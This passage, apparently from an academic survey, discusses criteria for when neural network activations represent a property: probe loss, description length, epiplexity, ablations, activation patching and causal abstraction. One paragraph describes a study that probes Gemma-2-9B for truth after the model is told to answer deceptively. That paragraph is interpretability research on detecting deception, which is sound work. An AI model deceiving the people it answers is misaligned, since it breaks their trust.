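Finzi and colleagues illustrate the difference with cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that a fixed rule updates at each step. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to do this almost perfectly, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30, the rows were effectively random for the models, so entropy was high and there was almost no epiplexity. Under rule 54, the models kept improving slowly as they learned more of the patterns, and epiplexity was high.

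We cannot search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from training. The simpler of their two methods takes the length of an online code for the data and subtracts the length of the same data encoded with the final model. For our 100 nouns and 100 verbs, this assigns about 10.5 of the 13.3 bits to learning the rule and 2.8 to the remaining uncertainty. They acknowledge that this method is not rigorous. Their more rigorous method usually gives an estimate several times smaller but tends to rank datasets in a similar order.

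There is also a version for predicting labels from inputs, which we can apply to activations. It distinguishes three cases:

- If a layer makes part of speech easy to read, a short program predicts it and few bits remain.
- If each prompt occurs once and has a coin toss as its label, the best program is again short, because it does not try to predict the tosses. A full bit per label remains.
- If each word has a random tag and occurs many times, the best program is long, because it stores the tags, and few bits remain.

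Low epiplexity alone therefore cannot be the mark of representation, since the coin tosses have it too.

Epiplexity can also fall when the observer gets more computing power. In another experiment with rule 54, models with little computing power had to learn many patterns and how they interact. Above a certain compute budget, a model could apply the short rule step by step, and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly. V-information restricts the decoder but not the computation used to find it, whereas Finzi and colleagues count training and prediction against the same budget.

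Description lengths and thresholds do not determine what a state is about. Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity measures the amount of structure "irrespective of its content". They trained models on chess games in two formats, and epiplexity was higher when the final board came before the moves. After further training, the models trained on that format were also better at judging which side was ahead. Their better performance on this task, rather than their higher epiplexity, suggests that they had learned more about the board.

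*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) extends epiplexity to an agent's internal state, defining it as the mutual information between that state and a variable Z that describes the environment. But the benchmark's designer chooses Z, and so decides in advance what the information is about. Donoway, Joren and colleagues use a similar subtraction in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) to measure what a model absorbs in fine-tuning. They state that their measure concerns predictive compression and "not semantic or representation-level information".

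### Where a cut-off might go

We would need a cut-off to say that an activation represents a property, rather than only how easily we can read the property from it. Dretske thought any cut-off below a probability of 1 would be arbitrary, and the same worry applies to a cut-off on a probe's loss.

Whitney and colleagues count a task as solved when the probe's average loss on new inputs falls below a chosen cut-off, and measure how much data this takes. With a cut-off of 0.1 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), a probe on ELMo's layer 1 needed about 238,000 examples to learn part of speech. With all the data, probes on layers 0, 1 and 2 had losses of 0.17, 0.08 and 0.09. All three layers would meet a cut-off of 0.2, layers 1 and 2 would meet 0.1, and only layer 1 would meet 0.085.

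They suggest setting the threshold at the loss of a large model trained on the raw input, or at whatever the application requires. An object detector, for instance, might need to be right in 80 per cent of video frames. These are reasonable ways to choose a component, but a layer should not stop representing part of speech because somebody trains a better model or needs a more accurate product.

Compression has a less arbitrary threshold at zero, but that threshold is too permissive. We could say that an activation represents a property if the labels take fewer bits to send with the activations than with only the frequency of each label. Like a low probe loss, a real reduction proves that the activations carry information about the property. However, the random tags at ELMo's layer 1 took only about half a bit each, far less than any code based only on the frequencies of the 45 tags would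 need, so layer 1 would count as representing the random tags.

A gain over an untrained network also has a natural zero, and it would exclude properties that are just as easy to read before training. However, the gain depends on which untrained network is used. Voita and Titov's untrained network kept the trained word vectors, so their comparison tested only what training added in the layers above. The result can also depend on the code. For whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code at layer 2 was longer for the trained network than for the untrained one (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits), but the online code was shorter (55 against 65 kilobits).

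### Recovering the input

*Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) proposes a criterion based on what we can recover from an activation, whatever caused it. An activation h represents a signal s if a chosen readout π gives π(h) = s. If s differs from the true signal, h misrepresents the input, provided that the system can get at least two different signals right. For example, if we use a person's report as the readout, and the person sees a rope but reports a snake, their brain state misrepresents the rope as a snake.

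In their experiments, the readout was a search for an input that would produce a given activation. They added noise to each activation and tested how far it could move before the original input became unrecoverable. Distance here is 1 minus the correlation between two vectors. In the lower layers of VGG19, an image classifier, they could move an activation by 0.7 and still recover the picture to within 0.1. They could often recover text from similarly disturbed activations in the lower layers of BERT, but recovery was much less accurate in GPT-2.

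Representation size is the greatest distance at which recovery still works. It was larger for eight pictures that VGG19 classified correctly than for eight that it misclassified, especially in later layers, and it was zero for images of random noise. Unlike mutual information, representation size can be measured for a single input, but it does not show which of the input's many properties the network represents.

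The cut-offs are again a matter of choice. Onoo and colleagues count a picture as recovered if it is within 0.1 of the original, and a text if fewer than 30 per cent of its tokens are wrong. If each word is one token, "It is now raining in Oslo" would count as a recovery of "It is not raining in Oslo", which means the opposite.

Their definition of misrepresentation also depends on the readout. If BERT's activations identify the sentence, a perfect search recovers "John danced waltzes across the room", and BERT has not misrepresented anything. A part-of-speech probe on the same activations might label the noun "waltzes" as a verb, and BERT would then have misrepresented it.

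### Dependence on the prior

V-information requires only a family of decoders, but a description length also requires a code. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that a family of models does not by itself determine a code. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines the description length of a function relative to a particular code.

We can see the effect in our online example. The probe added 1 to the count for each label, as if one noun and one verb had already appeared in each region. Suppose we add c instead of 1. A small c makes sense if we expect each region to contain only one kind of word, and a large c if we expect a mixture.

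| c | Cost of 8 labels | Cost of 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 bits | 3.4 bits |
| 1 | 4.6 bits | 13.3 bits |
| 10 | 7.3 bits | 60.2 bits |

Suppose representation required the activations to halve the description length of the labels. With eight words, the activations would represent part of speech only if we chose the smallest c. With 200 words, they would do so for all three values of c, so the choice of c matters less with more data when the regularity is this strong.

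Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, respond by comparing the best score that each kind of activation achieves across a set of priors. The score is the probability of the labels given the activations, averaged over all the probes that a prior allows. A higher probability is equivalent to a shorter description. Vectors of pure noise never beat pretrained ones, but noise is a weaker baseline than an untrained network, which still carries information about its input. For Turkish, fastText's word vectors scored higher than BERT's on every word-level task.

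This avoids having to choose a single prior, but someone still has to choose the set of priors. Immer and colleagues included linear probes and probes with one or two hidden layers. If someone added a prior that strongly favoured the one probe that reproduces our coin tosses, the description length of the tosses would be almost zero. We would reject that prior because nobody could have chosen it without knowing the tosses, but less extreme priors also favour some properties over others.

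The other criteria have the same dependence. With limited data, a probe's loss depends on how we penalise large weights, which amounts to a choice of prior. A comparison with an untrained network uses the same prior for both networks, so some of the prior's effect may cancel. Onoo and colleagues do not train a probe, but their search for images can include a component that favours natural-looking pictures. This may partly explain why noise images had a representation size of zero.

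### When two properties have the same labels

Suppose again that all 1,000 horse pictures in a dataset have the photographer's name in one corner and no other picture does. Labelling the pictures for "horse" then gives the same list of labels as labelling them for "has the name", so a probe's loss, its code length and its gain over an untrained network are the same for both properties, whatever the prior or cut-off. Recovering the picture does not distinguish the two properties either, because the recovered picture contains both the horse and the name.

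The code lengths can differ if some words have only one of the two properties, as happens with "noun" and "word after an article" in picture captions. A shorter code for the "word after an article" labels would show that the probe can learn that property more easily from these activations, but the network might still use "noun".

Martínez's *Representations are Rate-Distortion Sweet Spots* defends a purely informational account for an important family of cases. It uses the trade-off between a signal's rate (how many bits it carries) and its distortion (how unfaithful it is). A sweet spot is a point where using fewer bits would make the signal much less faithful and using more would improve it only a little. *The information-processing perspective on representation* (2025) adds the complexity of encoding and decoding as a third factor. A sweet spot is less arbitrary than a fixed cut-off because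 the shape of the trade-off determines where it is. But we have to say which errors count as distortion, and if we count only errors about horses, we have already chosen "horse" over the photographer's name.

### Representation as a matter of degree

Perhaps there is no threshold for representation. Many useful properties, such as warmth and baldness, come in degrees, and we can say that one room is warmer than another without knowing where warmth begins. Likewise, we could say that ELMo's layer 1 represents part of speech to a greater degree than its word vectors do, without deciding how much is enough to count as representation.

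*The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012) measures representation as the information that internal states share with the environment, given the current state of the sensors. In simulations, this quantity rose as networks evolved. For a language model, it depends on what we count as the sensors. If we count the whole input, the measure is zero for every layer, because an activation contains no information about the environment beyond what is already in the input. If we count only the latest token, the measure can be positive, because the activation also depends on earlier tokens.

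Baker and colleagues set no cut-off at the first of their three levels. The higher levels add requirements such as use, so a state cannot reach them just by carrying more information. Yetman wants a concept strict enough to explain behaviour. This does not require a sharp line, since an explanation can cite something that comes in degrees, as when we say that a plant died because it was too cold. But the quantity cited must affect what is being explained. Temperature affects the plant, whereas a code length measures what a sender and receiver could do with an activation.

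A scale also doesn't solve the problem of error. BERT's activations for "waltzes" might score highly for both "the word is a noun here" and "the word can be a verb elsewhere", since both are true and may be easy to read from the activations. Neither score would show that BERT wrongly represented the word as a verb in this sentence. To show that, we would have to find out how much BERT's output for the sentence depends on each piece of information.

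## Testing whether the network uses the information

A researcher can find out how much BERT's output depends on a piece of information by changing that information in an activation and letting the later layers finish the computation. Harding builds an account of representation around experiments of this kind. It has three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- **Information.** The pattern carries information about the property.
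- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** An activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding draws these criteria from existing theories, including Shea's account of task functions, and treats them as building blocks for a theory rather than as a definition.

### Turning the criteria into tests

The test for Information is the familiar one, a probe whose average loss on new inputs falls below a chosen threshold.

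Use is harder to test. We know every calculation that the later layers perform, but this doesn't tell us how they extract a property such as part of speech, or whether they do. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers. The researcher considers all the successful probes that might plausibly read the property as those layers do, for instance only linear ones, which is again a choice of decoder family. An ablation a of property Z then has to meet two conditions:

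H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)), for every such probe g for Z
KL(g′(h) ‖ g′(a(h))) ≈ 0, for every such probe g′ for any other property

H is the entropy of a probe's predictions, so under the first condition every probe becomes less certain about Z. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, so under the second condition the predictions about other properties hardly change. If the output then gets worse in the way we would expect from losing information about Z, the system was using that information.

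The kind of damage an ablation does matters as well as the amount. Suppose a language model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. If ablating grammatical number changes this to 50 per cent each, the model was probably using number. If it changes the continuation to "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, the model still distinguishes singular from plural, and the ablation has probably disturbed something else. Researchers can also try the ablation on inputs where number is irrelevant, and if performance falls there too, the ablation has removed more than number.

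The researcher tests for misrepresentation with a correcting intervention, which moves every plausible probe's prediction closer to the true label and again leaves other properties unchanged. If the output improves as expected, the original activation misrepresented the property. For "John danced waltzes across the room", the researcher would shift the activation towards "noun" and check whether BERT gave a higher probability that the sentence was grammatical.

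This test can reveal an error in a single activation, which mutual information cannot do. However, it depends on the probes reading activations the way BERT's later layers do. If the probes all label "waltzes" as a noun with near certainty, there is nothing to correct, even if the later layers process the word as a verb.

### Removing one property and nothing else

Harding's main example of a misleading ablation is a sentence with a gap, "The man with the children … at us", which BERT correctly fills with "waves" instead of "wave". Suppose BERT represents both the number of each noun and the sentence structure, which determines that the subject is "man" and not "children". A researcher reduces the information about number and finds that BERT now gives the two verbs equal probability. This may not show that BERT uses the information about number, because the same intervention may also have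 scrambled the sentence structure. BERT could then give the same result because it can no longer identify the subject.

This can happen even if number and structure are statistically unrelated, because one vector carries information about both. Suppose the activation for our sentence is (2, −1). A number probe uses the first component as its score, and positive means "singular". A structure probe's score is 0.6 × first + 0.8 × second, and positive means that "man" is the subject.

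| Activation | Number score | Structure score |
|---|---|---|
| Original: (2, −1) | 2 | 0.4 |
| First component set to zero: (0, −1) | 0 | −0.8 |
| Both components changed: (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.4 |

Setting the first component to zero puts the number probe's score at its decision threshold, but it also reverses the structure probe's classification. Changing both components avoids this reversal, but the activation has to move a distance of 2.5 instead of 2. The more similar the two probes' directions are, the further it has to move. If the structure probe computed 0.99 × first + 0.14 × second, the distance would be about 14. If both probes read the same direction, no intervention could change one score without changing the other.

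Harding's conditions are milder than this example, since they only require the number probe to become less certain. Researchers can also test the network on inputs that break the correlation between the two properties, or compare the ablation with random changes of the same size. They cannot control for every property, but training an extra probe takes little compute, so they can control for many. If two properties remain inseparable, Harding accepts that it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent.

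One widely used method, iterative null-space projection, does not account for the condition about other properties. The researcher trains a linear probe, deletes the directions it uses, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats this until linear probes fail. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, in which they applied this method to language models and measured how much performance dropped. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

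Harding points out that the deleted directions may also carry other properties, so a fall in performance does not show that the model used the target property. If performance does not fall, the model may still be using the property, because nonlinear probes can often recover it after the deletion and later layers might too.

### Readable but idle, influential but hard to read

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) write in *Decodability is Not Causality* that studies using amnesic probing found that a probe's success at reading a property need not match the property's importance for the task. Their own study examines this gap within a single linear probe for whether a statement is true, applied to the language model Gemma-2-9B after it was told to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations at one layer into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely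 each one's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how much a small change in each would shift the model's preference between answering "True" and "False". The top 200 features in the two rankings had only 22 in common, though this is more than the two or three expected by chance.

Tiwari and colleagues then ablated different groups of features. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27 per cent of the model's answers (with 54 features removed). Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6 per cent, and removing random ones changed 1 per cent. In five repeated runs with a smaller shared set of 23 features, the averages were 10.5, 5.9 and 1.0 per cent. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12.2, 8.5 and 1.0 per cent.

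The shared features had a larger effect partly because they were selected for how sensitive the answer was to them. The result for the probe-only features is more informative. Removing them changed the probe's own score much more than removing the shared features did, yet it changed fewer of the model's answers. The probe was still somewhat useful as a guide. Its ranking ignored how strongly each feature was active, and removing 16 features selected with this taken into account changed 17.6 per cent of answers, compared with 6.1 per cent for the 16 features closest to the probe's direction.

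Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count squares and rectangles and found mismatches, in both directions, between what could be decoded from a vector and what the vector did. The network divides an image into patches and keeps a vector for each patch, plus a summary vector that it uses to produce its answer. To test what a vector does, Huang and Chang used activation patching, which copies the vector from the network's run on one image into the same position in its run on another.

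In one test, the first image contained objects A and B, and the second contained only A. Researchers copied the vector for A from a middle layer of the network's run on the first image into its run on the second. The network's answer changed from 1 to 2, even though A was already in the second image. The vector for A evidently carried information about the rest of the scene, although linear probes could not read the count accurately from object vectors in these layers. In the final layers, probes could read the count from object vectors with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying those vectors no longer affected the answer. Probes could read the count from the summary vector with about 90 per cent accuracy by the middle layers, but copying it changed the answer only in the last layers.

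The likely explanation is that information moves between vectors as the network computes. In the late layers, the object vectors still contain the count but no longer pass it to the summary vector. In the middle layers, the summary vector already contains a good estimate of the count, but the object vectors may still be adding to it, and those additions would overwrite the effect of the patch.

By Harding's criteria, the object vectors in the final layers meet Information but fail Use. The middle-layer object vectors affect the answer, but this does not show that they represent the count. In tests with four objects, copying the vectors for three of them into an image that contained only one object never produced the answer 4. These vectors might carry a partial or approximate count, or some other property that the network later turns into a count.

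### How causal tests can mislead

An ablation can fail because it produces an activation unlike those the later layers normally receive. Suppose a unit is at 5 for singular subjects and 7 for plural ones, and the later layers treat any value below 6 as singular. Setting the unit to zero would then signal a clear singular instead of removing the information. BERT would still predict "waves" for our sentence, and we might wrongly conclude that it does not use the unit. Setting the unit to 6, halfway between the two values, would favor neither singular nor plural.

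Something similar may have happened in the Gemma experiment. In a test on 800 statements, ablating 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues explain that these features supplied evidence for "True", so removing them pushed the model towards "False" instead of making it uncertain. They also checked that the ablation was not simply breaking the model. It removed 5.7 per cent of the activation's length on average, and every output was still "True" or "False".

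Activation patching uses values the network has produced, which reduces this problem. But Harding objects that it cannot always replace a correcting intervention. If we copied in BERT's activation from a sentence where "waltzes" is more obviously a noun, we would be assuming that BERT represents the word correctly there, and we would need evidence for that too.

An ablation may have no effect because another part of the network compensates for the loss, as Harding notes, so it can help to measure the effect on the next layer as well as on the final output. The researcher may also have removed the wrong direction. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed directions from models trained on both images and text while the models solved problems posed only in words. In Chameleon-7B, removing one direction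 lowered accuracy on navigation puzzles by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on logical expressions rose slightly. In the larger Chameleon-30B, removing the direction they first chose had no such effect. They then estimated the direction again by passing real images through the model, and removing this new estimate selectively impaired navigation there too.

Zhang and colleagues also studied BAGEL, a model with separate pathways for understanding and generating images. A probe that used only one direction from the understanding pathway reached 73 per cent accuracy, yet removing that direction did not selectively damage spatial reasoning. The model may not use this information, or it may spread it over many directions. When they removed 16 directions at once, accuracy fell by 19.7 percentage points on spatial tasks and by 32.3 points on other tasks. The ablation destroyed other information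 that the model needed, so it could not show whether BAGEL used the spatial information.

### When every algorithm fits every network

To study how several pieces of information work together, researchers can use causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. They match each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network's activations. They then copy that part from one input's run into another's and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called interchange intervention accuracy.

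The matching part need not be a set of units. An alignment map can first rewrite the activation in new coordinates, provided that the step is reversible, and the researcher then swaps one or more of those coordinates. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, under four further assumptions:

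- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer is injective.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and suitably ordered, to hold the algorithm's variables.

Under the first two assumptions, the map can recover the input from the activation, so it can compute any variable in the algorithm and store it in a separate coordinate. By the third assumption, some activation produces the output that the algorithm requires after a swap, and the map can convert the altered coordinates into that activation. The map therefore performs the computation that we wanted to attribute to the network. The coin tosses raised a similar problem, because an unrestricted decoder could recover them from any injective layer.

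Sutter and colleagues' experiments show that such maps can be learned in practice, even for networks that cannot do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear and then picks the right one. With nonlinear maps, they reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. With linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy followed the model's progress during training more closely, but it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may perform part of the computation.

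Linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly, while unrestricted maps can find any variable. Researchers who intervene on activations therefore still need to choose a decoder family. But the learned maps had low interchange intervention accuracy when the test sentences contained names that were not in the maps' training sentences.

### Generalisation as a reply

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and do not ban complicated maps to avoid it. They compare it with older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. They think a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense if some map makes the two match, because we can use the map to control the network's output, but that a true statement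 about implementation is not always a good explanation.

They argue that a good explanation should help us predict what the system will do with new inputs or after more training. Suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces and has to say whether both pairs match or both differ. If the child compares the shapes, then the faces, then the two results, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. If the child then fails, we should doubt that the earlier success came from a general ability to judge sameness. Likewise, a map that works only for the names in its training sentences gives us little reason to think the network tracks the order of names.

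Geiger and colleagues expect an algorithm to generalise when the network encodes the algorithm's variables in ways natural to that network. They cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict how language models handle altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency. On this view, linear maps are a reasonable starting point, but a nonlinear map could also be acceptable if it led to successful predictions.

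This answers the triviality theorem by adding a testable requirement, but researchers have to decide which new inputs matter. The maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments generalised to new sentences with familiar names and failed only when the names were new. The reply also makes claims about representation depend partly on what we want to explain or predict.

Misrepresentation is another difficulty. Suppose a network correctly classifies pairs of objects as the same or different, except for one pair of different objects that it classifies as the same. The algorithm "check whether they are the same" fits the network almost perfectly, but "check whether they are the same, or are this particular pair" fits it exactly, and on that second description the network's internal state is never wrong. This is the disjunction problem again, applied to algorithms. Geiger and colleagues suggest that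 we may be justified in preferring the less accurate algorithm because it is simpler and so likely to predict more, or because the larger system treats the exception as an error and tends to correct it.

### Information that helps a system survive

The tests described so far measure use by the network's performance on a task, which someone has to specify. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, try to define meaningful information without assigning the system a goal or examining its history. They call information semantic if the system needs it to continue existing.

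Let X be the state of the system and Y the state of its environment. Scrambling replaces their joint distribution p(x, y) with p(x)p(y), so X and Y each keep their own frequencies but no longer carry information about each other. The value of the information is the difference this makes after a chosen time:

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

V measures how well the system maintains itself. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy, which is high when the system stays within a small range of states, as a living organism does.

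Moving rocks to different fields would not make them more likely to crumble within a year, so the information they carry about their surroundings has almost no value for them. The same is true of hurricanes moved to other warm seas for an hour. But if we moved birds that had hidden food to different parts of a forest, their memories would no longer match the hiding places, and more of the birds would die.

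Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble only part of the information to measure how much of it matters. Suppose an animal has 1 bit of information about which of two equally likely places contains food, and another 1,000 bits about its environment that make no difference to its survival. We can scramble the 1,000 bits without harming the animal, so only 1 of its 1,001 bits is semantic. Information that a system uses badly also counts as semantic. If a bacterium senses food and swims away from it, scrambling that information would help the bacterium survive, so the information has negative value.

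A trained network is more like the rock. Its file will last just as long if we shuffle which activations go with which texts. We could replace survival with success at a task, although Kolchinsky and Wolpert want to avoid goals that come from outside the system. (They acknowledge that the scientist also chooses V, but argue that continued existence is a more universal standard than any particular goal.)

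If the task for the 1,024 prompts discussed earlier is to say whether the last word is a noun, we could replace each prompt's activation with one from a randomly chosen prompt that has the same answer. This preserves 1 of the 10 bits that the layer carries about the prompt. If performance stays the same, the other 9 bits, including the information about the coin tosses, are unnecessary for the task.

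This excludes irrelevant information well, but it does not fully determine content. In the dataset where only the horse pictures have the photographer's name, keeping the information about horses also keeps the information about the name. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define a state's semantic content as the probabilities of different environments given that state, after all irrelevant information has been scrambled. Like Skyrms's vector, these probabilities are neither true nor false, so the theory would need something more to explain misrepresentation.

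### Content without use

On an opposing view, associated with Fodor, a state's content does not depend on what the system does with that state. His asymmetric dependence theory fits this view because its clauses mention a state's causes but not its effects. One reason for the view is that people can act very differently on the same thought. Someone who thinks it is raining may take an umbrella, stay at home or go out to get wet, depending on what else they think and want.

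Baker and colleagues discuss cases that might support this view. Working memory can hold information that never affects behaviour because the occasion to act on it never comes. They reply that we can still count this information as used if it affects the memory system. They also suggest that some errors, such as those of the person wearing prism glasses, are misuses of good information. To call the wearer's mistaken reach a misuse, we need to say what the information is about without relying on that reach. A defender of a use-based theory can appeal to how the system normally uses such states, as Millikan does.

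Showing that a network uses an activation may also not settle what the activation represents. Baker and colleagues note that neuroscientists have known for decades which area of the frog's brain controls its attempts to catch prey, but they still disagree about what the area's activity represents.

The object vectors in the counting network's final layers carry information about the count, but nothing later in the network reads them. They can therefore represent the count only if representation doesn't require use. The same question arises for system B, which stores the hidden bit θ in its register and then ignores it. B's behaviour fits equally well with saying that B represents θ but fails to use it, or that B does not represent θ.

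But anyone who drops Use needs another way to limit what a state represents, since an injective layer carries complete information about every labelling of its inputs. Fodor's condition would exclude many of these candidate contents, but when we applied it to a network, it favoured pixel patterns over horses. Dropping Use would also not help explain BERT's mistake about "waltzes". Even if an activation can mean "verb" without affecting anything, it can explain why BERT rejected the sentence only if it affected the output.
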